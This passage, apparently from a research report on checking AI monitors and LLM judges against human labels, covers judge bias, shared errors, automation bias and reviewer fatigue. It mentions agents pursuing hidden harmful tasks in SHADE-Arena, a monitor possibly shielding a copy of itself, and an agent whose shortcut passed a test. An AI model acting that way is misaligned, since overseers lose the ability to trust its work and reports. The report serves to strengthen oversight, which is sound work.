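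Neither method is perfect. Two wrong answers can differ in how convincing they are, though Roytburg and colleagues found similar results when they compared only identical wrong answers. Together, the studies suggest that many judges have a modest bias and that some of the more capable models have a larger one. Most of the models tested date from 2024, so it is uncertain whether the bias keeps growing in the much stronger models that companies now use as supervisors.

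Even a modest bias can matter when models are close in quality. In May 2026, Awuni and colleagues found that neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that ranks models by win rate, were typically about one percentage point apart. A bias of 6.7 points isn't directly comparable with those win rates, but it is large enough to cast doubt on a close result when the judge is related to one of the models.

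### Shared mistakes

A judge can also be too lenient because it would have made the same mistake itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked a wrong option at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

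Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Even two people who had never met would choose the same wrong option more often than chance predicts. The figures therefore don't show how much of the overlap comes from similar training.

The study also estimated which factors are associated with a larger overlap. On the first leaderboard, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. An increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with a rise of about 5 points in the overlap. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company was associated with a rise of nearly 7 points, and sharing a base architecture with a rise of nearly 8. Using another company's model as the judge should therefore reduce the overlap, but may leave most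 of it in place.

The researchers then used single models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves.

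*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduced a more refined measure, CAPA. It uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa, but defines chance agreement as how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would choose the same option. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, and they would choose the same wrong option in a third of those 4%. Chance agreement is therefore about 65%. If the models actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also accounts for the models' confidence.

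The researchers had nine judges, without an answer key, mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the average correlation between marks and similarity (CAPA) was 0.84. Some of that correlation reflects ability, since strong models resemble strong judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although on the multiple-choice version Qwen 2.5 7B scored 41% and Llama scored 51%.

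A second experiment used 12 pairs of models, each with a stronger student trained on labels from a weaker supervisor. Students improved more on tasks where the two models were less similar. This effect was much weaker, but still present, after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy.

All of these results are correlations, and nobody has yet made a judge less similar without also changing its ability. They also don't supply the correlation between two monitors' misses, which is needed to calculate how many bad transcripts both would miss. Two models can get a multiple-choice question wrong by choosing different answers, but two monitors that both miss a violation always give the same wrong label. The company therefore has to measure how often its monitors miss the same violations.

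### Whether panels of judges help

If judges make different mistakes, a majority vote should correct some of them. Feng and colleagues tested two panels of three judges and compared each with its most consistent member. With strong judges, the share of conflicting verdicts fell from 7.2% to 6.7% on the easy set and from 25.0% to 24.5% on the hard set. With weaker judges, it fell from 13.3% to 11.6% and from 41.5% to 40.0%. These gains are small for three times as many verdicts, and were proportionally smaller on the hard set, where the company would need them most.

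Having judges debate often gave worse results than using one judge. When several copies of a small Qwen model took on different roles and discussed each pair, conflicting verdicts rose from 13% to 33% on the easy set and from 39% to 65% on the hard set. Debate also made a larger Qwen model worse on the easy set, but better on the hard set.

Dev and colleagues found that using a panel of judges did not improve accuracy on agent transcripts. Their best panel of three was right on 90.6% of the 32 edited transcripts, the same as the best single judges. A test this small could have missed a small improvement, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

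Ba and colleagues found that majority votes by panels of five to seventeen judges were wrong on 19% to 37% of items, depending on which of five benchmarks they used. The error rate was highest on LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell which answer follows an instruction, and lowest on a test of whether they can detect invented facts. The researchers didn't compare the panels with their best members, so these figures don't show whether panels make fewer errors than one judge would.

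Even a unanimous panel of AI judges can be wrong. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, every judge chose the answer that people had rejected. The method that Ba and colleagues proposed in October 2026 gave this verdict a high risk score because the judges' preferences were unusually sensitive to a change in answer order. Catching such cases is useful, but the method is far from reliable. Given one wrong and one correct panel verdict, it ranks the wrong one as riskier about 70% of the time, averaged over the five benchmarks. A much simpler measure of the panel's uncertainty does so 67% of the time.

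The choice of panel members also affects the result. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel from four model families with a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the competing models. The two panels' verdicts differed on 18.5% of comparisons. A company that uses a panel should therefore prevent any one developer's models from dominating it, and check how often the result changes when a member is removed. It should also compare the panel with its best single judge on human-labelled items, because the extra judges may cost more without adding much accuracy.

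### From graded answers to monitoring

Judging the edited agent transcripts in the Judge Reliability Harness comes closest to a monitor's work. Besides the 16 transcripts with violations, Dev and colleagues made 16 that followed the rubric. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five violations and wrongly failed one good transcript, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed two violations and wrongly failed four good transcripts. Both judges were right on 26 of 32 transcripts, but a company worried about missed violations should prefer Gemini. The samples are small, but they show why overall accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a monitor.

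These transcripts test whether a judge notices violations, not whether it would withhold a report to protect another model. The researchers in these experiments never told the judge that a bad verdict would have consequences, such as the retraining or withdrawal of the model it was grading. A judge's slight bias towards familiar prose, or its lack of one, may not predict whether it would report a copy of itself for sabotage.

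Researchers could test this directly by varying only the agent's stated identity or the stated consequences of a report. Because the transcript would stay the same, neither familiar writing nor a shared blind spot could explain a difference in verdicts. The researchers would also need harmless transcripts to check whether the monitor had become more lenient in general or only about real violations.

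In a UK AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored the related GPT-6 Astra. The reported comparison varied what the monitor could read but not which model produced the record, so it can't show whether the monitor would have caught more violations by an unrelated agent.

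## Studies that compare AI labels with human labels

Experiments that swap or edit answers can expose an AI judge's errors without any human labels, but they don't show how often the judge disagrees with people on ordinary material. Researchers who use an AI judge in a large study often check it by having people label a sample of the same items. This resembles re-annotation at a company, except that most researchers do it only once.

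### Five comparisons

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether chatbots help with research misconduct, such as inventing data. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each of 21,600 replies complied or refused, and three people independently labelled 997 of them. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined how chatbots treat people who confide in them or chat casually. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.6, applied nine rules, including bans on unprompted flattery and on claiming to have a body or hobbies. Pairs of people labelled 90 replies and, in a second round, another 180.

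*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines what chatbots do when a user disputes an answer. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 32,340 replies on four scales, one of which records whether the chatbot kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim. One expert labelled 320 of the replies, and a second expert also labelled 100 of those. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2025) examines whether the YouTube videos that Gemini 2.5 Pro cites support its claims. Three AI judges assessed 11,943 claims, and two people labelled 203.

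The fifth comparison comes from NVIDIA's study of AI judges. Han and colleagues had 54 models and three people score 1,994 answers against a reference answer. Values in the table are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, unless shown as percentages.

| Task | Sample labelled by people | AI with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot refuse to help with misconduct? | 997 replies | 0.857 (GPT-5.5), 0.868 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 0.852 to 0.894 |
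| Did the reply break a rule on social conduct? (first round) | 90 replies | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| The same (second round) | 180 replies | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Did the chatbot keep its disputed claim? | 320 replies, 100 of them labelled twice | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| The same study, average of all four scales | The same replies | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Does the cited video support the claim? | 203 claims, 49 of them labelled twice | 80% to 95% | 88% |
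| Does the answer match the reference? | 1,994 answers | 0.005 to 0.813 (54 models) | 0.801 |

In most rows, the AI judge agrees with people nearly as well as people agree with one another. The first row isn't quite a fair comparison, because Meguimtsop and colleagues compared the judges with the majority label from three people, which smooths out individual mistakes, but compared the people with one another in pairs. When they compared each judge with one person at a time, kappa ranged from 0.804 to 0.922.

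### Judges that agree with each other

In the misconduct study, the two AI judges agreed with each other (kappa 0.942) more than either agreed with the human majority, and more than any two people agreed with each other. They gave the same verdict on 96.3% of replies. A company that checked GPT-5.5 only against Claude Opus 4.7 would therefore have estimated GPT-5.5's error rate at 3.7%, but people disagreed with it on 9.2% of the sample.

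The published figures also show roughly how often both judges departed from the human majority on the same reply. GPT-5.5 departed from it on 9.2% of replies and Claude Opus 4.7 on 8.5%, and the judges disagreed with each other on 3.7%. Because each reply has only two possible labels, the judges disagree exactly when one of them departs from the majority and the other doesn't. Both therefore departed on about (9.2% + 8.5% − 3.7%) ÷ 2 = 7% of replies. If their departures had been independent, both would have departed on only 0.8%.

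This corresponds to a correlation (φ) of about 0.77, even though the judges come from different companies. The estimate is rough because the 3.7% comes from the full set of replies and the other two figures come from the sample. It also counts both false alarms and misses, and the human majority may sometimes have been wrong. Still, 0.77 is far above the near-zero φ in the examples where a second monitor helped most.

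The problem was worst when the request hinted at misconduct without stating it. In one, a researcher whose experiment had stopped early asks how to write it up so that the unfinished run doesn't weaken the paper's story. On replies to these requests, the judges agreed with each other 92% of the time (kappa 0.85) but with the human majority only 77% to 78% of the time (kappa 0.53 and 0.55). By the same calculation, both judges disagreed with the majority on about 19% of these replies. People found the replies difficult too, and all three annotators agreed on only 77% of them.

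Surprisingly, both judges again agreed closely with people on the most disguised requests (kappa above 0.9 for each). Those requests ask for something concrete, such as a finished row of a results table, so it is probably easier to tell whether the chatbot supplied it.

The overall kappas for this study are somewhat inflated. A fifth of the replies answer legitimate requests, which have their own pair of labels that nobody could confuse with the pair for improper requests. This lowers the agreement expected by chance, which raises kappa. On the improper requests alone, the published agreement rates imply a kappa of just under 0.8 between each judge and people, and about 0.91 between the judges.

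Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern with flattery. People agreed fairly well with one another on when praise was excessive (kappa 0.76), but three judges from different companies agreed much less with people (0.33 to 0.44) than with one another (0.68 to 0.82 across the full set of replies). The human figures rest on 20 replies, so they are imprecise.

In the video audit, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast gave the same verdict on more than 96% of claims, but largely because both accepted nearly all of them. In one of the two human-labelled samples, Grok accepted 14 claims that the annotator considered unsupported.

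Some evidence therefore supports Thomas and colleagues' warning about circular validation, in which one AI is used to validate another. A second judge is still useful for finding cases to examine, because when two judges disagree about a clear rule, at least one must be wrong. Their agreement is much less informative, because they may share mistakes that only human labels on the agreed items can reveal.

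### Bad judge or unclear rubric

A low kappa between a judge and people may mean that the judge is bad or that the rubric is unclear. Comparing different people's labels helps distinguish these causes. In their second round, Huang and colleagues collected two human labels on each of 20 replies per rule. The table shows kappas for five of the nine rules.

| The reply must not... | People with one another | Claude Opus 4.6 with people | Gemini 3.1 Pro with people | GPT-5.4 with people |
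|---|---|---|---|---|
| invent personal details | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| try to prolong the conversation | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| flatter the user | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| defer to the user's mistakes | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| imitate human speech | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

People applied the flattery rule fairly consistently, so the problem there is more likely to be the judges than the rule. On the rule about imitating human speech, people agreed with one another less than Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them, so the researchers should clarify the rule before they conclude that the judge is at fault or replace it. Twenty replies per rule are enough to suggest where the problems might be, but too few to rank the judges on any single rule.

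The rule against prolonging the conversation shows that a rubric can work for one judge and fail for another. People applied the rule almost identically, but GPT-5.4 barely agreed with them. Across the full set, GPT-5.4 flagged 79% of the relevant replies and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 49%. Huang and colleagues had revised their rubrics until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading, and they suggest that other judges may read the same wording differently. A company that replaces its judge may therefore also have to rewrite its instructions, even if people found the old ones clear.

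All three judges ranked the 26 chatbots in nearly the same order (rank correlations of at least 0.96), but they gave very different violation rates. Claude Opus 5.5 broke 28.5% of the rules it was tested on according to Claude Opus 4.6, and 41.2% according to GPT-5.4. A company could use any of these judges to choose between chatbots, but if it had set a maximum violation rate of 35%, Claude Opus 5.5 would pass with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and fail with GPT-5.4.

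Sometimes both people and the judge struggle to apply labels because the distinctions are too fine. Alnasser and colleagues found that much of the disagreement about disputed claims was over how far a chatbot had revised its answer. When they merged "kept" with "softened" and "dropped" with "replaced", kappa rose to 0.67, both between the judge and the first expert and between the two experts. A company that needs to know only whether the chatbot abandoned a claim can use the two merged labels.

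The two kappas in that study were similar (0.52 and 0.54), but the judge often disagreed with the experts on replies that they had labelled alike. The experts gave the same one of the four labels to 69 of the 100 replies they both read, and the judge matched them on only 45% of those 69. With the merged labels, it matched the experts' shared label 85% of the time. The 100 replies seem to have been unusually hard for the judge, because it must have matched the first expert on at least 75% of the other 220 to reach its overall rate of 71%. Since similar kappas don't rule out this kind of disagreement, a company should also report how the judge does on the items where people agree.

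### Who does the labelling

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello compared their three judges with each annotator separately:

| Agreement with | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 (102 claims) | 90.2% | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| Annotator 2 (101 claims) | 95.0% | 94.1% | 90.1% |

All three judges score better against annotator 2's labels than against annotator 1's. For GPT-5.2, the gap is probably too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that annotator 1 accepted, which the researchers attribute to the model's stricter standard for what counts as overstating a source. But the annotators labelled different claims in these two samples, so annotator 1's claims may have been harder to judge.

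Huang and colleagues' first round is a cleaner example because each pair of annotators labelled the same 30 replies. Claude Opus 4.6, the judge, had a kappa of 0.77 with one member of the first pair and 0.43 with the other. The two people disagreed on just four replies, and the judge's labels matched the same person's on all four. A company that employed only one of them would have reached a very different view of the judge depending on which one it chose.

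The choice of annotator also affects conclusions about the system under test. GPT-5.2 labeled 12% to 19% of Gemini's claims unsupported, depending on the subject, while the other two judges labeled about 4% to 7% unsupported. Someone who shares annotator 1's tolerance for mild exaggeration might prefer the lower figures. More labels from the same person won't settle how much exaggeration to allow, so the company has to decide that and write it into the rubric.

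Labellers can also share a bias. Huang and colleagues used members of their own research group, who may read the rules more alike than outsiders would. Training probably helps to explain the kappa of 0.80 among Han and colleagues' annotators. Training annotators is sensible, but the kappa then measures agreement among people who have learned a particular reading of the rubric.

Labels also depend on the evidence the labellers see. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's judges worked from transcripts, titles and descriptions. When Gemini 3 Flash processed the videos themselves for 997 claims, it changed about 125 labels from unsupported to supported, roughly a quarter of the claims it had first called unsupported. People and a judge who read only the transcript can agree that such a claim has no support and both be wrong.

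### Testing whether an AI is as good as a person

Huang and colleagues concluded from their first round that the judge agreed with people about as consistently as people agreed with one another, because the two kappas differed by only 0.05. But the human kappa of 0.76 came from 90 replies, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.62 to 0.90. A small gap in such a small sample is weak evidence that the judge and people are equally good, and two formal tests set a clearer standard.

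Han and colleagues' test, Judge's Verdict, has two steps. A model's scores must first have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 of the 54 models passed this step. The second step compares the model's agreement with people to their agreement with one another:

z = (model's average kappa with people − average kappa between people) ÷ standard deviation of the kappas between people

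Han and colleagues call a model "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. They classified 23 models as human-like and four as super-consistent.

Three people form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from just three numbers, and the result depends heavily on how much they happen to vary. Suppose the pairs have kappas of 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, and a model averages 0.78 with the same people. The model's z is about −2.4, and it fails. If the pairs instead have kappas of 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, their average is still 0.80, but the model's z is about −0.5, and it passes.

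The number of models that qualify also depends on the cut-off. Eighteen would have qualified with limits of −0.5 and 0.5, and 33 with limits of −1.96 and 1.96. The published scores are also higher than the formula suggests. Llama 3.3 70B got a slightly positive z although its kappa of 0.786 was below the human average of 0.801, and one model passed with a kappa of 0.753. Han and colleagues say that the human average varies with the model that joins the group.

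It is unclear whether a super-consistent judge is better than a human-like one. The super-consistent judge may avoid the slips that individual people make, or it may follow the majority view and ignore reasonable objections. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish between these two possibilities. Researchers would need items whose correct labels they knew independently to tell them apart.

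The alternative annotator test requires the AI to beat at least half of the human labellers, and it doesn't rely on a standard deviation calculated from three numbers. Its weakness is that careless labellers are easier to beat.

Suppose an AI judge gives the right yes-or-no label 85% of the time. Two of the three human labellers are right 95% of the time and the third 80%, and everyone's mistakes are independent. Ignoring sampling error and the test's small allowance for the AI, the judge beats only the third labeller, so it fails. If a second labeller who is right 80% of the time replaces one of the more accurate ones, the judge beats two of the three and passes, though its accuracy has not changed. A company should therefore check its labellers on items with known answers before it relies on a pass.

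Both tests take human agreement as the standard, so a judge scores higher for repeating the human annotators' mistakes than for avoiding them. Both also average over items, so a judge could miss every serious violation and still pass if such violations were rare. The judges in Han and colleagues' study also had a reference answer, which made their task easier than that of a monitor, which has no correct transcript for comparison.

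### Rare faults and missing verdicts

Balanced samples make it easy to compare a judge with people, but they can give a false impression of the judge's recall. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave annotator 2 a sample with roughly equal numbers of claims that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted and rejected. Gemini 3 Flash had rejected all 46 claims that the annotator found unsupported, which looks like perfect recall.

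In the full set, however, Gemini 3 Flash had rejected only about 5% of the claims. The sample contained about 50 accepted claims and no misses among them, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%. That rate would mean roughly 650 misses among the more than 11,000 claims it accepted, which is more than the number it rejected. Its true recall could therefore be below 50%. Nothing in the study suggests that recall is this low, but the sample is too small to rule it out.

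When one label is rare, a single item can also change kappa noticeably. On legitimate requests in the misconduct study, GPT-5.5 differed from the human majority on two of 200 replies (kappa 0.87) and Claude Opus 4.7 on three of 199 (kappa 0.79). None of the five studies tested whether a judge would catch rare, deliberate sabotage by an agent, and good agreement on chatbot replies is poor evidence that it would.

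Items without a verdict can drop out of the comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 returned no usable verdict on 979 of the 21,600 replies, so its agreement figures cover only the rest. It failed most often on the most disguised requests, 7% of the time. A company should count missing verdicts separately and send those transcripts to a person, especially if they cluster around suspicious behaviour.

### Repeating the comparison

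Few published studies repeat the comparison with people over time. Netflix's researchers repeated it weekly, but only for five weeks. Repeated checks matter most for long-running tests. For example, *TimeSage-EV* (Yao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of data-analysis agents that gains new material every month, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash judges how complete, faithful and readable the agents' reports are. Comparing its judgments with human labels on this year's reports won't establish whether it can still assess next year's agents.

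Han and colleagues tested successive versions of models on the same answers and human labels. Kappa with people was 0.811 for Llama 3 70B, 0.798 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.786 for Llama 3.3 70B. These differences are small, but they give no reason to expect an upgrade to improve agreement. Among OpenAI's models, kappa rose from 0.723 for GPT-4 to 0.792 for GPT-4.1, then fell to 0.720 for GPT-5-chat. All the models received the same instructions, which may have suited some better than others, but the same is true when a company switches models without rewriting its instructions.

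Agreement can also fall when the judge hasn't changed. The same judges applied the same rubrics in both of Huang and colleagues' rounds, but GPT-5.4's kappa with people fell from 0.60 to 0.44 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.72 to 0.59. Agreement among people fell only from 0.76 to 0.73. The second round gave equal weight to all nine rules, including some that had rarely appeared in the first, and chance may also have contributed. A company that changed its sample this way could easily have mistaken the drop for drift in the judge.

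## How reliable the human reviewers are

Human reviewers also make mistakes. When Huang and colleagues had pairs of people apply the same rules to chatbot replies, their agreement (kappa) was only about 0.75. Random mistakes mostly make the results less precise. It is worse if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes as the AI supervisor, because the company will then overestimate the supervisor.

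According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the more a system does by itself, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on. They are then least prepared when they most need to step in. Bainbridge also expected some of the damage to come late, because automated systems monitored by former manual operators were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have" (quoted in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, 2026).

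Many of today's transcript reviewers learned to program before agents could do it for them. Their successors may not have had that practice, so a company shouldn't assume that future reviewers will be as good as current ones.

### What a visible AI label does

Reviewers shouldn't see the monitor's labels because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's verdict too readily. Thomas and colleagues warn that showing annotators an AI label can make them less accurate when the label is wrong. They cite an experiment in *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024), where participants labelled short texts with no AI help, with an AI label, or with a label and the model's explanation for it. The tasks were to decide whether one sentence followed from another and to identify a text's position on an issue.

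Megagon Labs, the research company behind the study, reports in an article with the same title that correct AI labels made people more accurate and wrong ones made them less accurate. Adding an explanation to a wrong label made no difference. Overall, people who saw labels and explanations did better on the sentence task, and AI help had no significant effect on the other task. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI labels are harmful on average, but they did make people less accurate on the items the AI got wrong, which are the ones re-annotation is meant to find.

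Showing reviewers the AI's labels can also make the AI look much better than it is. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts who labelled the topics of transcripts agreed with a language model 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a larger experiment, with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks. Suggestions didn't make people faster, but made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. Grading the model against these labels instead of labels from unaided people raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.56 on some categories.

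AI estimates can also sway experts on more objective tasks. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue image was above 25%, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their judgment to agree with the AI 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgment in 38. The paper puts automation bias at about 7% (38 out of 560). But the 560 include cases where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher.

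*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias rates of at most 9% in either group. It tested whether people follow wrong advice, but not whether they overlook a problem the machine failed to mention, which is the risk when a monitor passes a bad transcript. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, cites error rates of around 55% in flight-simulator studies where pilots had the information they needed to catch the error. These figures come from very different tasks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

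Reviewers may accept an AI's wrong answers partly because rejecting them takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers controlled which figures were wrong and randomly required some participants to supply a correction whenever they rejected one. Those participants accepted more wrong figures than the others did. A review form that asks for a written explanation only when a reviewer marks a transcript as failing could have the same effect.

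Attitudes towards AI, which Beck and colleagues had measured in a separate survey a week earlier, predicted performance better than any demographic factor. Sceptics caught more errors, and enthusiasts relied too heavily on the suggestions. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

Reviewers of agent transcripts can take the same shortcut. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes a reviewer who checked 90 records of agents' work with the automatic labels visible, and confirmed all the labels on 67 of them in a single step. The paper acknowledges that this favours agreement, but kappa was still only 0.29 for the label for whether an agent had verified its results.

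### Rare faults and long transcripts

In the first month of the earlier monitoring example, reviewers found 2 bad transcripts among 2,000 that the monitor had passed. At ten minutes per transcript, someone reading only unflagged transcripts full-time would see about one violation a month. It is hard to stay alert under those conditions. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent.

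Companies should mix in flagged transcripts to hide the monitor's verdicts, and this also makes violations less rare. In the example, 152 of the 2,200 transcripts reviewed would be bad, or about one in 14. But the monitor would have caught almost all of these, so reviewers might learn to look for the kinds of violations it catches and overlook others.

Long transcripts are also hard to review carefully. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five agents worked together to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A reviewer with ten minutes would have to skim the messages, even for a task this simple. In the tumour-cell experiment, experts under time pressure didn't give in to wrong advice more often, but when they did, their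 estimates were further from the truth.

Some faults are invisible to a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory testing AI agents on routine work. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the test marked it correct. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined the agent's steps.

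The laboratory's lead researcher also described a subtler error. Some programming languages number items from zero and others from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one video frame, while the code still runs and the graph looks plausible. A reviewer needs to know both the biology and the programming to catch this. These cases come from one laboratory, so they show what kinds of error can go unnoticed but not how common they are.

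### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading the requests. Users also get less practice at the work the agents do, so they become worse at judging it. If developers then reward models for users' approval, the models may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

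Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiments. The evidence is strongest for automation bias. There is also some evidence of careless review. In one study, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Evidence that AI use causes a lasting loss of skill is more limited. It includes users' own reports and a study, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as initial evidence, that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The training loop is a plausible prediction, but they don't show that it has happened.

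The slogan also overstates the evidence, which mostly concerns people who hand their own work to an AI and then approve the result. A reviewer who doesn't see the monitor's verdict still has to judge the transcript, and may stay in practice at doing so. But reading transcripts doesn't maintain the skills of writing code or investigating a break-in. The risk of losing skills is probably greatest for employees who review transcripts and also leave most of their technical work to agents.

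Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as its plan unfolds. This difference is important for someone who must approve actions immediately, but less so for re-annotation, where the agent has already finished and the reviewer can take time or ask a colleague.

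Passi and Singh argue that companies often make users responsible for an agent's failures without giving them the means to prevent them. They want developers to make agents' work easier to inspect, and organisations to give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent. Their fieldwork supports the point that checking only the final answer isn't enough, but it can't establish their broader claim that agents will always need human oversight. The two publications aren't fully independent, because Passi worked on both.

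### Human labels as evidence

People reading long agent transcripts have done worse than the best AI monitors in at least one test. Poor preparation may sometimes contribute. SHADE-Arena is a set of tasks in which agents try to carry out a hidden harmful task alongside their assigned one. According to *Think Fast* (2026), its human monitors had coding backgrounds and experience reviewing AI output, but only basic training for this job.

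If reviewers can be less accurate than the monitor, their labels can't be assumed correct when measuring its accuracy. Suppose a monitor labels 95% of a balanced set of transcripts correctly, reviewers label 90% correctly, and the monitor's mistakes are independent of the reviewers'. They will agree on 86% of transcripts, with both right on 85.5% and both wrong on 0.5%. A company that treated the human labels as correct would conclude that the monitor was wrong 14% of the time, when its true error rate was 5%.

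When they disagree, the company therefore needs to find out who was right, if possible by checking network records or running the agent's code. It should also check some of the cases where they agree, since they may have made the same mistake.

People who are less accurate can still contribute. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI system from Google DeepMind checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Both could search the web.

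| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 sentences it was least sure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with an AI assistant showing people evidence from its searches | 91.3% |

On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and unaided people 71.3%. People were less accurate than the AI overall, but they helped because they were more accurate where it was uncertain. The method wouldn't catch a monitor's confident errors, so it can't replace checking a random sample. The "correct" answers in this study came from people, whom Jain and colleagues describe as high-quality raters. The study therefore shows that some people's labels deserve much more trust than others', not that AI has made human judgment unnecessary.

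Mediocre reviewers can also detect a serious blind spot in a monitor. If the monitor misses every violation of one kind and the sample contains five of them, reviewers with a 50% chance of recognising each violation will find at least one 97% of the time. They would underestimate how common these violations are, but the company would know that the monitor misses them.

### Employees and outside annotators

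Employees can often judge better than outsiders whether an agent broke the rules, because they know which systems it was allowed to use and what normal work looks like. They can also read transcripts that contain confidential code or security details, while an outside annotator may have to work from a redacted version that omits the crucial evidence.

Research on automation bias also gives some reason to prefer reviewers who know the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that suited their field, while many of the nine used online workers with no knowledge of the subject or stake in the result. The tasks differed too, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

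General online workers are a weak standard even for much simpler material. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) reports that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk reached at most 81.5% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for GPT-4. Thomas and colleagues recommend using experts to define difficult categories and settle disputes. An outside security specialist would be a much better comparison for an employee than an online worker paid by the item.

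However, employees may share the company's assumptions about what counts as acceptable. A reviewer whose whole team lets its agents open a neighbouring team's files may not see this as a violation. Employees may also have an interest in the result, since finding many missed violations could delay a product. If staff at an AI company are unusually enthusiastic about AI, the results from Beck and colleagues suggest they may be too trusting, although that experiment tested members of the US public.

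Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from the output they approve. At a minimum, the team that built an agent or its monitor shouldn't label the sample used to judge it. Outside reviewers face less pressure from product teams, but if the company chooses and pays them, they may still want to keep its business.

A company could have employees label most of the transcripts and have outside specialists, bound by confidentiality agreements, label some of the same ones. Suppose both groups label the same 200 transcripts and disagree on 15, with the employees more lenient in 12 of those cases. That split is unlikely to be random, since chance would produce one at least this uneven only about 4% of the time. The split doesn't prove that the employees are wrong, because the outsiders may have misunderstood what the agent was allowed to do, but someone independent of the product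 team should examine those 12 transcripts.

### Which remedies are worth using

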